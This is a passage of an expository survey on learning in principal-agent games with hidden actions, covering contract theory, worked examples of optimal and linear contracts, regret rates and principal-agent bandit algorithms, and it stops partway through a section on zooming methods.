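# Learning in principal-agent games when the agent's actions are hidden

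## The hidden-action problem and what learning adds to it

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do a task. The principal receives the value of the result, while the agent chooses how to do the work and bears its cost. Examples include shareholders and managers, insurers and drivers, and a firm and the contractor who trains a model for it. It is a hidden-action problem, which economists also call moral hazard, when the principal cannot see what the agent does and so cannot pay for it directly. Insurance is the textbook case. Ellingsen (2016) explains in *Popular information*, a background article on that year's prize in economic sciences, that a driver with full cover may grow careless, so an insurer could safely offer full cover for true accidents only if it could see every careless act.

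The classical theory, which dates mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, assumes that the principal cannot see the agent's action but knows which actions he could take, what each costs him, and how likely each is to lead to each result. A buyer who hires a stranger on an online platform knows little of this. Since 2014, researchers, mainly computer scientists, have developed a second literature on how well a principal can do when she has to learn these things from repeated dealings.

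### The model

*Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, 2014) opened that literature with the case of a requester who posts small jobs, such as proofreading a page of English, on a marketplace like Amazon Mechanical Turk. The requester is the principal and the worker is the agent. The worker's action is either to read carefully, which takes more time, or to skim. The requester doesn't see this action, only whether the finished page has few errors or many. Careful workers sometimes miss errors and skimmers sometimes get easy pages, so the requester can't be sure from the finished page whether the worker read it carefully.

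A contract is a list of payments, one for each possible outcome, that the principal announces before the agent acts. For example, it might pay 50 cents for any finished page and another dollar if the page is clean. The agent takes the action with the highest expected payment minus cost, which is his best response to the contract. If two actions tie, the usual convention is that he takes the one the principal prefers, since a tiny extra payment would make him choose it anyway. In the basic model both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff, not how much it varies.

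Finally, the model assumes limited liability, which means that no payment may be negative. The principal can withhold a bonus but cannot fine the agent. This is realistic, since few proofreaders would compensate a client for a bad page. The assumption also matters a good deal to the theory's results, as a numerical example shows.

### A worked example: 4, 3.5 and 3

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses an example in which the agent has three possible actions and the three possible outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal.

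| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Expected value | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose first that the principal can see the action and pay for it. She offers 2 for action 3, which exactly covers the agent's cost, and nothing for any other action. She receives 6 on average and keeps 4. No arrangement can give her more, because 4 is the largest surplus any action creates and the agent, who can get zero by doing nothing, won't accept less than that.

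Now hide the action. The principal still wants action 3, but she has to make it more attractive than action 2 through payments on outcomes alone. Write t₀, t₁ and t₇ for the payments on the outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7. The agent prefers action 3 to action 2 when

(1/6)t₁ + (5/6)t₇ − 2 ≥ (1/2)t₁ + (1/2)t₇ − 1,

which simplifies to t₇ − t₁ ≥ 3. The best outcome has to pay at least 3 more than the middling one. Since t₁ cannot fall below zero, the cheapest way to open that gap is to pay 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the other two. The agent then expects 2.5 from action 3 and has 0.5 left after his cost. Action 2 would also leave him 0.5, and he breaks the tie in the principal's favour. She keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

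The principal loses this half unit to the agent only because of limited liability. If she could impose fines, she could pay him 2.5 for the outcome worth 7 and charge him 0.5 for the outcome worth 1. The gap between the two payments would still be 3, but the expected payment would drop to 2 and her expected profit would return to 4. Or she could sell him the whole project for 4 and let him keep whatever it yields. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) defends limited liability on the ground that it excludes trivial solutions in which nobody needs a contract.

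In the general method, the principal repeats the calculation for every action. She writes down the conditions under which the agent prefers that action to each of the others, then finds the contract that meets them with the lowest expected payment. The conditions are linear inequalities in the payments, and the expected payment is linear too, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. She then subtracts each action's minimum expected payment from its expected value and chooses the action with the largest difference. Dütting and colleagues trace the method to work by Grossman and Hart in 1983. In the example, action 1 needs no payment and yields no profit. Action 2 needs an expected payment of 1, which the principal can provide by paying 1 for either of the two better outcomes, and leaves her 4 − 1 = 3. Action 3 leaves her 3.5, so she chooses it.

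A small change to this best contract can sharply reduce the principal's profit. If the payment on the outcome worth 1 rises from 0 to 0.01, the gap falls just below 3, so the agent switches to action 2 and the principal's profit drops from 3.5 to about 2.5. In larger problems the best contract can also look odd, and may even pay the agent less for a better outcome.

Much of the literature therefore studies linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share α of the value produced, as a sales commission does. Action 2 leaves the agent 4α − 1 and action 3 leaves him 6α − 2, so he does nothing when α is below 1/4, takes action 2 when it is at least 1/4 but below 1/2, and takes action 3 when it is 1/2 or more. Within each range the principal does best with the lowest share. She keeps three quarters of 4 at a share of 1/4 and half of 6 at a share of 1/2, so she earns 3 either way, half a unit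 less than under the optimal contract. A share of 1/2 pays 0.5 for the outcome worth 1 and 3.5 for the outcome worth 7. The gap between the two payments is 3, as in the optimal contract, but each payment is 0.5 higher.

With n actions, the best linear contract may earn as little as 1/n of what the best contract of any kind earns, but never less. The worst cases need many actions and a wide spread in both costs and expected values. But Carroll proved in 2015 that linear contracts give the highest guaranteed profit to a principal who knows only some of the actions open to the agent. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (2024) attributes their central place in the theory to this sort of robustness.

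### Which actions a principal can induce at all

For some actions the linear program has no solution, so no contract, however generous, makes the agent choose them. A principal can induce an action if and only if no mixture of the agent's other actions produces the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost, a condition Dütting and colleagues credit to Hermalin and Katz's *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (1991).

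Sekiguchi (2001), in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models*, explains the easy direction. If a mixture of other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes as the intended action at a lower cost to the agent, the agent always does better by randomising. Payments depend only on outcomes, so every contract pays the same on average for the mixture as for the action. Surprisingly, the converse also holds. If no such mixture exists, some contract will always implement the action.

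We can add a fourth action to the example, with a one-third chance of the outcome worth 1 and a two-thirds chance of the outcome worth 7. An agent who tosses a fair coin between actions 2 and 3 produces the same chances at an average cost of 1.5. If action 4 costs 1.6, no contract can induce it, because the coin toss gives the agent the same expected pay at a lower cost. If it costs 1.4, the contract that pays 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise is enough. Limited liability doesn't affect whether an action can be induced, because the principal can add the same amount to every payment without changing how the agent ranks his actions. It does affect how much she must pay to induce the action.

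Sekiguchi also gives a quick sufficient test, which an action passes if it makes some outcome more likely than every other action does. All three of the original actions pass, each on a different outcome.

The condition also means that a principal who sees only outcomes can never distinguish an agent who takes action 4 from one who tosses a coin between actions 2 and 3, however many rounds she watches. To tell them apart, she would need evidence about the action itself.

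### What changes when the principal has to learn

All of these calculations used the numbers in the table. Without those numbers, the principal cannot write down the inequalities and can only post contracts and observe the outcomes. *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard round for linear contracts. The principal commits to a share, the agent chooses his best response without her seeing it, chance determines the outcome, and the principal sees the outcome and pays. They repeat this for T rounds, and she may change the share each time.

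Models differ in how much the principal knows at the start. In *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026), she knows the possible outcomes and what each is worth to her, but not the agent's actions, his costs or the outcome probabilities. In *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026), the only thing she doesn't know is the agent's cost per unit of effort. Results from the two settings therefore concern rather different questions, even when both are called learning from outcomes.

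Suppose that the principal in the worked example doesn't have the table and offers a share of 45 percent. The agent takes action 2. She can infer little from one outcome, since both action 2 and action 3 sometimes produce a 1 and sometimes a 7. Twenty rounds at the same share would produce, on average, about ten sevens under action 2 and about seventeen under action 3, so a pattern starts to form. Over those rounds she earns an average of 2.2 a round, while the best linear contract would have earned her 3. She also gets no evidence that raising the share by five percentage points would make her profit jump to 3. Ai and colleagues identify these jumps as the main irregularity of the problem. A small change in pay can switch the hidden action, so the profit from one contract is a poor guide to the profit from nearby contracts.

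Regret puts a number on the cost of learning. It is the principal's total shortfall against a benchmark, usually the best single contract that she could have used in every round:

Regret after T rounds = T × (expected profit per round of the best fixed contract) − (total expected profit the principal earns).

The twenty rounds at 45 percent add 20 × 0.8 = 16 units of regret against the best linear contract.

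Researchers grade a learning method by how fast its regret grows with the number of rounds, T. The average loss per round goes to zero if regret grows more slowly than T. For example, a regret of √T means an average loss of 1/√T. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss never shrinks, and the principal has in effect failed to learn. The table shows what several rates imply when values lie between 0 and 1 and the constant in front of the rate is 1.

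| Regret grows like | Average loss after 10,000 rounds | Average loss after 1,000,000 rounds | Rounds until the average loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| T^(2/3) | 0.046 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| T^(9/10) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 10^20 |
| T | 1 | 1 | never |

If regret over T rounds grows as T^(1/2), a principal needs four times as many rounds to halve her average loss. She needs eight times as many if regret grows as T^(2/3), and about a thousand times as many if it grows as T^(9/10). Regret of T^(9/10) still counts as learning in the mathematical sense, but the improvement is too slow to be useful to almost any business.

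The theorems behind these rates usually leave out constant factors, which can be large, and most of them describe the hardest case that fits the assumptions, so a given principal may do much better. The benchmark matters as much as the rate. In the worked example, the benchmark is 4 for a principal who can pay for the action, 3.5 for one who may use any contract on outcomes, and 3 for one who uses only linear contracts. A principal with no regret against the best linear contract would still earn a quarter less than one who sees the action.

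### What the principal may see

How fast a principal can learn depends heavily on what she observes, and the possibilities form a rough ladder.

At one extreme, the principal sees the agent's action before she pays and can pay for it directly. In *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024), the principal offers a bonus for one option, sees which option the agent picks, and pays only if he picks the one she named. She still has to learn the smallest bonus that will sway him and how much each option is worth to her.

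In a setting with less information, the principal sees the action only after she has paid. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, with pay based on the outcome. The principal cannot base that payment on the action, but she can later sort past outcomes by action and estimate the outcome probabilities for each one separately. Sekiguchi suggests a reason for this timing: the action may take a long time to come to light, and an agent short of money must be paid before then and cannot return the money later. Wu and colleagues obtain regret of about √T when the principal can pay for actions directly, and about T^(2/3) when she pays on outcomes and sees the action afterwards, under some technical assumptions. If she already knows the agent's costs, the latter rate improves to about √T.

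In the middle of the ladder, the principal has a monitoring signal, which is any evidence about the action beyond the outcome, such as a log made while the agent works, a location trace, or an inspection that sometimes errs. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived the condition under which such imperfect evidence improves on paying by results alone. The principal is close to the top of the ladder if the signal is accurate and the agent cannot tamper with it, but she may be little better off than with no signal if he writes it himself.

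Below that, she sees only the outcome, like the requester with her proofread page. The same can be true when computers do the work. Poiani and colleagues describe a firm that outsources the training of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The provider may annotate data extensively and tune the system with care, or may run a cheap standard procedure. The firm sees how accurate the classifier is on test data, but not which procedure produced it. Even if the provider's machines recorded every step, the firm would still need access to that record and some reason to believe it.

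In the setting with the least feedback, the principal sees only her own reward. Ai and colleagues point out that this tells her less than seeing the outcome would, because two outcomes can leave her with the same profit after payment, and she then cannot know which occurred. A principal who pays by outcome must ordinarily observe the outcome, but a client would see only her reward if a platform graded the work, paid the worker and passed on a single net figure. The guarantee that Ai and colleagues prove does not cover such a client.

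A 2023 theorem, cited by both Bacchiocchi and colleagues and Poiani and colleagues, does not fit on the ladder but helps to explain it. It concerns a principal who sees neither the action nor the outcome, but learns the exact expected profit of each contract she posts. For linear contracts, her regret grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of T, a quantity that is below 3 after a million rounds. If she instead sees a single random outcome each round, the best rate that any method can guarantee is about T^(2/3) when the agent may have many actions. So much of the difficulty comes from noise in the outcomes, not from the hidden action itself. A principal who could offer one contract to thousands of similar agents at once and average the results would come close to the easier case.

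### Who is learning

In most of these models, only the principal learns. In the crowdsourcing model of Ho and colleagues, a new worker arrives in every round, knows his own costs, and chooses his best response. He has no reason to plan ahead because he does not expect to meet this principal again. Wu and colleagues defend a similar assumption for large internet platforms, where each person accounts for so little of the traffic that his choices hardly affect what the platform learns. The assumption is harder to defend for a persistent agent, who meets the principal in every round and might hold back now to get better terms later.

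The agent may instead be the learner. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024), the agent does not know the principal's strategy and adjusts his choices based on his results in earlier rounds. This reverses the usual order of moves, so the agent settles on his behaviour first and the principal responds.

The principal and the agent may also both learn at once. In *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023), the agent runs a bandit algorithm, a rule for choosing among options of unknown value by trying them, while the principal sets bonuses without seeing what the agent earns from each option. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) studies an agent who picks the option with the best average so far, counting the bonus, and also one who occasionally tries another option. Here, even if the principal sees every action, the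 same bonus can lead to different choices at different times, because the agent's estimates of what the options are worth to him change.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these questions comes from theorems, simulations, field studies and experiments with language models. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, and often comes with a proof that no method could do better, but it isn't evidence that the assumptions hold. The assumption that most needs checking is that agents best-respond. Ho and colleagues rely on it for their proofs but acknowledge a considerable literature suggesting that workers often depart from it. They expect their method to work despite some departures.

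Simulations can show how long learning takes over a realistic number of rounds, and they can handle tasks too complicated for exact analysis. For instance, *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when nobody knows the costs and probabilities, a neural network trained on past dealings with the agent can replace the linear programs. However, a simulated agent responds to pay in whatever way the programmer chose.

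Field studies observe people who drive real trucks or care for real patients, and can show whether a tracker or an inspection changes what they do. But they seldom reveal the cost of effort, and without it nobody can compute the best contract or the regret against it. In experiments with AI agents, the experimenter can keep a full log of the agent's actions, withhold it from the principal, and check afterwards what the principal missed. It is less clear what payment means to such an agent. Dütting and colleagues observe that providers now mostly charge for language models by subscription or by the token (the small unit of text that a model processes). Payment by results would reward the provider, and may or may not change how the model itself behaves.

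## Theorems for a principal who sees the action

Learning is easiest for a principal who sees what the agent does and can pay for it directly. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) introduced a model of this case in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Unobserved Agent Rewards and Perfect-Knowledge Agents*. The principal in their model still has to learn how much the agent likes or dislikes each action. One of their examples is a shipper who wants a carrier's trucks to collect goods on the way home instead of returning empty. The shipper offers side payments for particular routes and sees which routes the carrier takes, but never sees the carrier's profit. Another example is a clinic that pays patients to keep taking their medicine. They assume that the clinic can often see whether a patient complies, which is reasonable if a nurse watches each dose but much less so if the patient takes the pills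 at home.

### The principal-agent bandit

Researchers call this model a principal-agent bandit, after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. In each round, the principal posts a bonus for each option. The agent adds each bonus to his own value for that option and picks the option with the highest total. The principal sees his choice, pays the bonus for it, and receives a random reward whose average depends on the option. The agent knows his own values, but the principal starts out knowing neither those values nor her own average rewards.

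Scheid and colleagues simplify the principal's task by having her put a bonus on only one option at a time. The bonus has to cover the gap between the agent's value for that option and his value for his favourite. The first two columns of figures below come from their simulation, and the other two are derived from those two.

| Option | Agent's own value | Principal's average reward | Smallest sufficient bonus | Principal's profit after the bonus |
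|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.38 | −0.31 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Without an incentive, the agent picks option 2 and the principal earns 0.24. If she offers slightly more than 0.26 for option 3, he switches to it and she earns about 0.62.

### Finding the bonus by binary search

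Suppose the principal doesn't know the figure 0.26, only that it lies between 0 and 1. She can find it quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible bonuses.

1. She offers 0.5 for option 3. The agent would get 0.73 + 0.5 = 1.23 from it, against 0.99 from option 2, so he takes it. The bonus she needs is at most 0.5.
2. She offers 0.25. Option 3 is now worth 0.98 to him, so he picks option 2. She needs at least 0.25.
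3. She offers 0.375, halfway between the two limits, and he takes option 3. The range is now 0.25 to 0.375.
4. She offers 0.3125, then 0.28125, then about 0.2656, and he accepts each time. He refuses about 0.2578.

After these seven offers she knows the bonus to within 0.008. For a game of 10,000 rounds, Scheid and colleagues would have her make 14 offers for each option, or 70 in all. She then adds 1/10,000 to each upper limit to avoid ties. After that she overpays by at most 2/10,000 a round, or 2 units over the whole game.

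Every step depends on seeing whether the agent took option 3. If the principal couldn't see his choice, she would have to guess it from her own reward, which averages 0.88 under option 3 and 0.24 under option 2. In the simulation, rewards vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, so she could infer very little from one reward. Even if she knew both averages, she would need to repeat an offer about 27 times to cut her chance of a wrong guess to one in twenty. Over 14 steps she would still have about an even chance of at least one mistake, and one mistake sends the search into the wrong half of the range. She also wouldn't know whether she owed him the bonus.

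Once she has the bonuses, she only has to learn her own average rewards. She subtracts each option's bonus from its reward and applies any standard bandit method. Her regret grows like √T, apart from a logarithmic factor, or only like log T when the best option is clearly better than the rest. No method can do much better in general, because a principal who knew every bonus from the start would still face an ordinary bandit problem. In the simulation, averaged over 100 runs of 10,000 rounds, her regret nearly matched that of a principal who knew the bonuses in advance.

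Dogan and colleagues had already achieved regret of about √T with a different method. Their principal posts bonuses on all the options at once. Whenever the agent makes a choice, she learns that his value for that option plus its bonus was at least as high as the same sum for every other option. She keeps only the lists of values that fit all his choices so far, and sometimes posts random bonuses to rule out more lists. She can learn only the differences between his values, since adding the same amount to all of them wouldn't change his choices, but the differences are all she needs. Scheid and colleagues object that the guarantee worsens exponentially with the number of options. They also found that the method needed careful tuning in their simulation, because some runs with too little exploration never settled on a good policy.

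Searching option by option is impractical if there are thousands of options or if the menu changes every round. Scheid and colleagues therefore also study options described by d features, where the agent's value is a weighted sum of the features. The principal puts large bonuses on two options so that the agent will consider only those two, and his choice between them narrows down the possible weights. Her regret grows like d√T, again up to a logarithmic factor. However, the proof allows for up to 192 × d × log(dT) rounds of searching. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, that limit is about 22,000 rounds, which is longer than the game itself, so the guarantee is of little use unless the game is much longer. They didn't simulate this version because it is laborious to program.

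### Agents who are still learning what they like

A customer who has never tried a product doesn't know exactly how much he will enjoy it. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani allow for this by letting the agent make mistakes, provided they become rarer. The chance that he doesn't pick his best option in round t can be at most a constant times √(log(2t)/t). With a constant of 1, that is about 23 percent in round 100 and 3 percent in round 10,000. The principal's regret over T rounds grows like T^(11/12), so she needs about 4,000 times as many rounds to halve her average regret per round.

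Junyan Liu and Lillian Ratliff improved considerably on this rate in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*. They also allowed for an agent who knows only the average of his own results so far.

Plain binary search can fail against such an agent. Suppose he has tried option A four times, with an average reward of 0.6, and his average for option B is 0.4. He needs a bonus of 0.2 to choose B, and the principal has correctly narrowed the range to between 0.125 and 0.25. She offers 0.1875. He refuses, takes A, and happens to receive 1, which raises his average for A to 0.68. The bonus he needs is now 0.28, which is outside her range. If she keeps halving the range, her offers will approach 0.25, and she will never learn that 0.25 is too little.

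Liu and Ratliff repair the search with an extra check. Whenever the agent refuses an offer, the principal immediately repeats the last bonus that he accepted. If he refuses that too, she knows that the target has moved and stops searching. She then adds a margin for later changes in his averages. She must also occasionally pay him to choose options whose combined value to the two of them is low, because one of these may be his current favourite. The bonus for any other option depends on how it compares with that favourite, and if he has tried the favourite only a few times, one lucky or unlucky result can change the bonus a lot.

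An agent who sometimes explores at random may refuse for reasons unrelated to the bonus. The principal therefore repeats the whole search several times, so that at least one search is probably free of exploration. She can't tell which one, so she tries the resulting bonuses from smallest to largest until one works reliably. Before giving up on an option, she also runs several tests and goes by the majority result. The table shows the best rates that Liu and Ratliff report, without logarithmic factors.

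| What the agent knows about his own values | Does he sometimes explore? | Regret grows like |
|---|---|---|
| True averages | No | √T |
| True averages | Yes | √T (previously T^(11/12)) |
| His own results so far | No | √T |
| His own results so far | Yes | T^(2/3) |

They don't know whether the last rate can be improved. Their method also requires the principal to know an upper limit on how often the agent explores, which would be hard to obtain for a real customer. For agents who go by their own results, the benchmark is the best bonus in each round given the agent's current averages, rather than one fixed bonus for the whole game.

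### When the action comes to light only after payment

Wu and colleagues study a principal who must base payment on the outcome and learns afterwards which action the agent took. She can no longer offer a bonus for a specific action, but she can still search for the payment at which the agent switches from one action to another.

In the first section's example, action 2 costs the agent 1 and produces the outcome worth 7 half the time, while action 3 costs 2 and produces it five times in six. Suppose the principal pays only for that outcome. She sees that he takes action 2 when she pays 2.5 and action 3 when she pays 4. She tries 3.25 and afterwards learns that he took action 3. At 2.875 he takes action 2. Her offers approach 3, where he is indifferent between the two actions. At 3, action 3 raises his expected pay by (5/6 − 1/2) × 3 = 1, so it must cost him 1 more than action 2.

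To do that sum, she needs the outcome probabilities of both actions. She can estimate them because she knows which action produced each outcome, but she has to make the agent take each action many times, including actions that are bad for her. If she uses n rounds for this, she loses an amount proportional to n, and her estimates are off by about 1/√n. That error loses her about T/√n over the rest of the game. The two losses balance when n is about T^(2/3), so her regret also grows at a rate of about T^(2/3).

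The result requires two assumptions. First, each action must make some set of outcomes clearly more likely than any other action does, a condition similar to Sekiguchi's test. Second, the principal must start with one contract for each action that is sure to induce it, even if the contract pays far more than necessary. Wu and colleagues suggest that she could get these contracts by asking the agent to list his terms for different levels of service. Without them, the search can take exponentially many rounds in related games.

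A principal who already knows the agent's costs can avoid most of the expensive sampling. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a job is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Careful work costs the agent 1/2 and always succeeds. Careless work costs nothing and fails with a probability μ that the principal doesn't know. If she pays p for success, the agent works carefully when p − 1/2 ≥ (1 − μ)p, which simplifies to p ≥ 1/(2μ).

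If μ is 0.8, the agent switches to careful work at a payment of 0.625, which leaves the principal 0.375, more than the 0.2 she would earn by paying nothing and getting careless work. She could estimate μ by letting the agent work carelessly for T^(2/3) rounds, but searching for the payment at which he switches takes only about log T rounds. Once she finds 0.625, she can calculate that μ = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. In larger problems the same idea brings her regret down to about √T, provided that no two actions cost nearly the same and that the agent chooses each action under a fair share of the possible contracts.

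| What the principal pays for | Steps in each project | Does she know the agent's costs? | Regret grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | One | No | √T |
| Outcome | One | No | T^(2/3) |
| Outcome | One | Yes | √T |
| Outcome | Several, and the agent plans ahead | Yes | √T |

### Projects with several steps

The last row of the table covers projects with several stages. At each stage the agent acts, the project moves to a new state that both parties can see, and the principal pays him based on the old and new states. She learns his action after each payment. The agent plans over the whole project, so he may accept a loss now to reach a state where he will earn more later.

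The agent has a reason to plan because limited liability often leaves him with a surplus, like the half unit he kept in the first section's example. Suppose a freelancer's first task can lead to either of two follow-up jobs, one of which will leave him a surplus of 0.5 and the other nothing. He will work towards the job with the surplus as if reaching it paid an extra 0.5. The principal has to allow for this when she sets the pay for the first task.

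If the principal knows all the costs and probabilities, she can work backwards from the last step, which is an ordinary contract problem. She solves it for every state, then counts the surplus the agent would keep in each state as part of his pay at the step before. Wu and colleagues prove that this method gives the best contracts and that a computer can find them in reasonable time.

A principal who doesn't know the probabilities can search one step at a time. She varies the payments at one step and leaves the later contracts alone, so the agent's future surplus stays fixed and any change in his behaviour comes from the payments she varied. Her regret then grows like √T, but in the version that a computer can run efficiently, the factor in front of √T grows exponentially with the number of steps. If one of the constants in the assumptions is 1/2, part of the regret is multiplied by 512 in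 a ten-step project. A second version avoids this factor, but the paper gives no efficient way to compute the contracts it uses. The paper leaves open whether any method can both run efficiently and avoid the exponential factor.

### Would the agent report his action truthfully?

These results all require the principal to learn the action after she pays, even though her payment can't depend on it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a content platform that asks creators how much time they spent on their work. They argue that creators have no incentive to misreport this as long as their payment doesn't depend on the answer.

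The argument works within their model, where each agent deals with the principal only once. By the time a creator answers, nothing he says can affect what he earns. This removes his reason to lie but doesn't give him a reason to be accurate. A creator who has forgotten how long he spent, or who wants to seem hard-working, loses nothing by giving a wrong answer.

The argument fails for a persistent agent because his answers help set his later contracts. Suppose the careful and careless worker from the earlier example deals with the same client every round. He switches to careful work at a payment of 0.625, but says he worked carelessly whenever she pays less than 0.75. Her search therefore settles on 0.75. He then works carefully and keeps 0.25 a round instead of 0.125, while her profit drops from 0.375 to 0.25. She still prefers careful work, since careless work would earn her only 0.2. He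 gains by lying even though his pay in each round doesn't depend on his answer in that round, which is the condition the argument requires.

The client might catch him by comparing his answers with the results. If he calls ten jobs in a row careless and all ten succeed, she should be suspicious. But he can avoid detection by really working carelessly in the few rounds when she offers between 0.625 and 0.75. He loses at most 0.1 a round on average by doing this, and his answers are then true, so even a perfect log of his actions would show nothing wrong.

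So when the record is accurate, a persistent agent can't lie about what he did, but he can still act as if he had different preferences. In a five-option example from Scheid and colleagues, an honest agent gets 0.99 a round and the principal gets 0.62. An agent who also knows the principal's average rewards could act as if option 4 were his favourite and hold out for a bonus of about 0.81 on option 3. He would then get 1.54 and leave her 0.07. To keep up the act, he has to choose option 4 whenever he refuses an offer and loses 0.38 each time, but the search is short and he gains 0.55 in every round afterwards. Scheid and colleagues think that a principal facing such an agent can do no better than learn the preferences he pretends to have.

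The survey is most defensible on a large platform that pools many people's answers, since one creator's answer then hardly changes anyone's future pay. Even there, creators as a group might earn more if the platform believed that good work requires higher payments. They would then share an interest in shading their answers, and none of them would lose anything by doing so. Wu and colleagues also mention that the principal could forgo the survey and repeat the same contract until it could infer from the outcomes, with enough confidence, which action the agent was taking. This would take more rounds, and it works only if the actions lead to different outcomes.

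### When agents differ in unknown ways

So far, the principal has been learning about a single set of preferences. On a real platform, each round may bring a different kind of person. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that seeing the action may not be enough in that case.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and best-responds, much as an agent responds to a contract. In this version, the leader faces a new follower each round, drawn at random from several types. She doesn't know what types exist, what each wants, or how common each is. After each round she sees the follower's action but not his type.

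Their theorem relates her regret to L, the number of bits needed to write down any of the followers' payoffs. For every learning method, there is a game of about 2^(2L) rounds where her regret is also of order 2^(2L). Her average loss therefore doesn't shrink over that time, even though the game has only a few actions and types. If L is 32, a common size for numbers in a computer, 2^(2L) is about 18 billion billion.

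The proof uses a large family of games. In each one, the leader earns something only if her strategy falls within one small region, where every type takes the one action that is useful to her. The region is in a different place in each game, and she sees the same behaviour whenever she misses it. Binary search doesn't help because she can't tell from a miss which direction to look in, so in the worst case she has to try the regions one by one.

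If she also learns the follower's type after each round, her regret falls to about √T. In Bollini and colleagues' algorithm, she estimates how common each type is, sets aside the very rare ones, and maps how each of the others responds. She then drops the strategies that are clearly worse and repeats the process with half the margin of error. The number of rounds she needs can still grow exponentially with the number of her own actions.

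The impossibility result covers Stackelberg games in general and isn't proved for contracts in particular. It doesn't apply to at least one simple contract problem. If the agent can only accept or refuse a job, and his cost is drawn at random each round, the principal's problem is much like that of a shop choosing a price. Wu and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Kleinberg and Leighton that regret in this case grows like √T, even though the principal never learns anyone's cost. In their own model, they avoid the difficulty by assuming that the principal can observe the agent's type, arguing that many platforms already have a lot of data about their users and creators.

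## Theorems for a principal who sees only outcomes

The binary searches in the last section worked because the principal learned after every offer whether the agent had switched actions. A principal who sees only outcomes has to infer a switch from its effect on the outcomes, which takes many rounds at each contract. She also can't assume that what she learns about one contract holds for nearby contracts.

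### Where profit jumps

Linear contracts show the problem most simply. The table shows what the principal earns at a range of shares in the first section's example.

| Agent's share | Agent's action | Expected value | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 2 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 26% | 2 | 4 | 2.96 |
| 40% | 2 | 4 | 2.40 |
| 49% | 2 | 4 | 2.04 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 | 3.00 |
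| 51% | 3 | 6 | 2.94 |

Raising the share from 49 to 50 percent would increase the principal's profit by almost 1. But if she had tried only 26, 40 and 49 percent, she would have seen her profit fall steadily and might reasonably decide to cut the share. This jump violates the assumption, made by most methods for searching a continuous range, that nearby options earn similar amounts.

As the agent's share rises, the principal's profit can jump up but not down. A larger share makes the agent care more about value relative to his own cost, so the expected value he produces never falls. Paying slightly too much is therefore what Dütting and colleagues call the "safe" direction. If the principal pays 26 percent when 25 would be enough, she loses 0.04, whereas if she pays 24 percent she loses 3. If profit could also jump down, the best share might lie in a range too narrow to find, and Bacchiocchi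 and colleagues note that no method could then guarantee that the average loss shrinks.

When the principal sets a separate payment for each outcome, paying more is no longer always safe. The best contract in the example pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing otherwise. Adding 0.01 to the payment for the outcome worth 1 costs the principal about 1, as the first section showed.

### Zooming in on promising contracts

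Ho and colleagues, who began this line of research, describe a contract by its steps, meaning how much more it pays for each outcome than for the next worse one. Their method groups contracts into cells, each covering a range for every step. It tries only two contracts from a cell, the one with the smallest steps and the one with the largest.

The two can stand in for the rest under the assumption that, of any two actions the agent can take, one is at least as likely as the other to reach every level of quality or better (first-order stochastic dominance). The three actions in the example satisfy this assumption. Larger steps can then only raise the expected value and the expected payment, so every contract in the cell has a value and a payment between those of the two contracts tried.

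Suppose a cell contains the contracts that pay between 0 and 1 for the outcome worth 1, and between 2.5 and 3.5 more than that for the outcome worth 7. At the lowest payments in the cell, the agent takes action 2, which produces an expected value of 4 for an expected payment of 1.25. At the highest, he takes action 3, which produces an expected value of 6 for an expected payment of about 3.92. The principal's expected profit from any contract in the cell is at most 6 − 1.25 = 4.75 and at least 4 − 3.92 = 0.08. The difference, about 4.67, is the cell's "virtual width". The true range of expected profit is narrower, from 1.5 to 3.5, but the principal can estimate the virtual width from outcomes alone.

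In each round, the principal picks the cell with the highest optimistic estimate of profit. Once she has tried a cell often enough that its virtual width clearly exceeds the sampling error, she splits it into smaller cells. She soon stops visiting unpromising cells, so they stay large.

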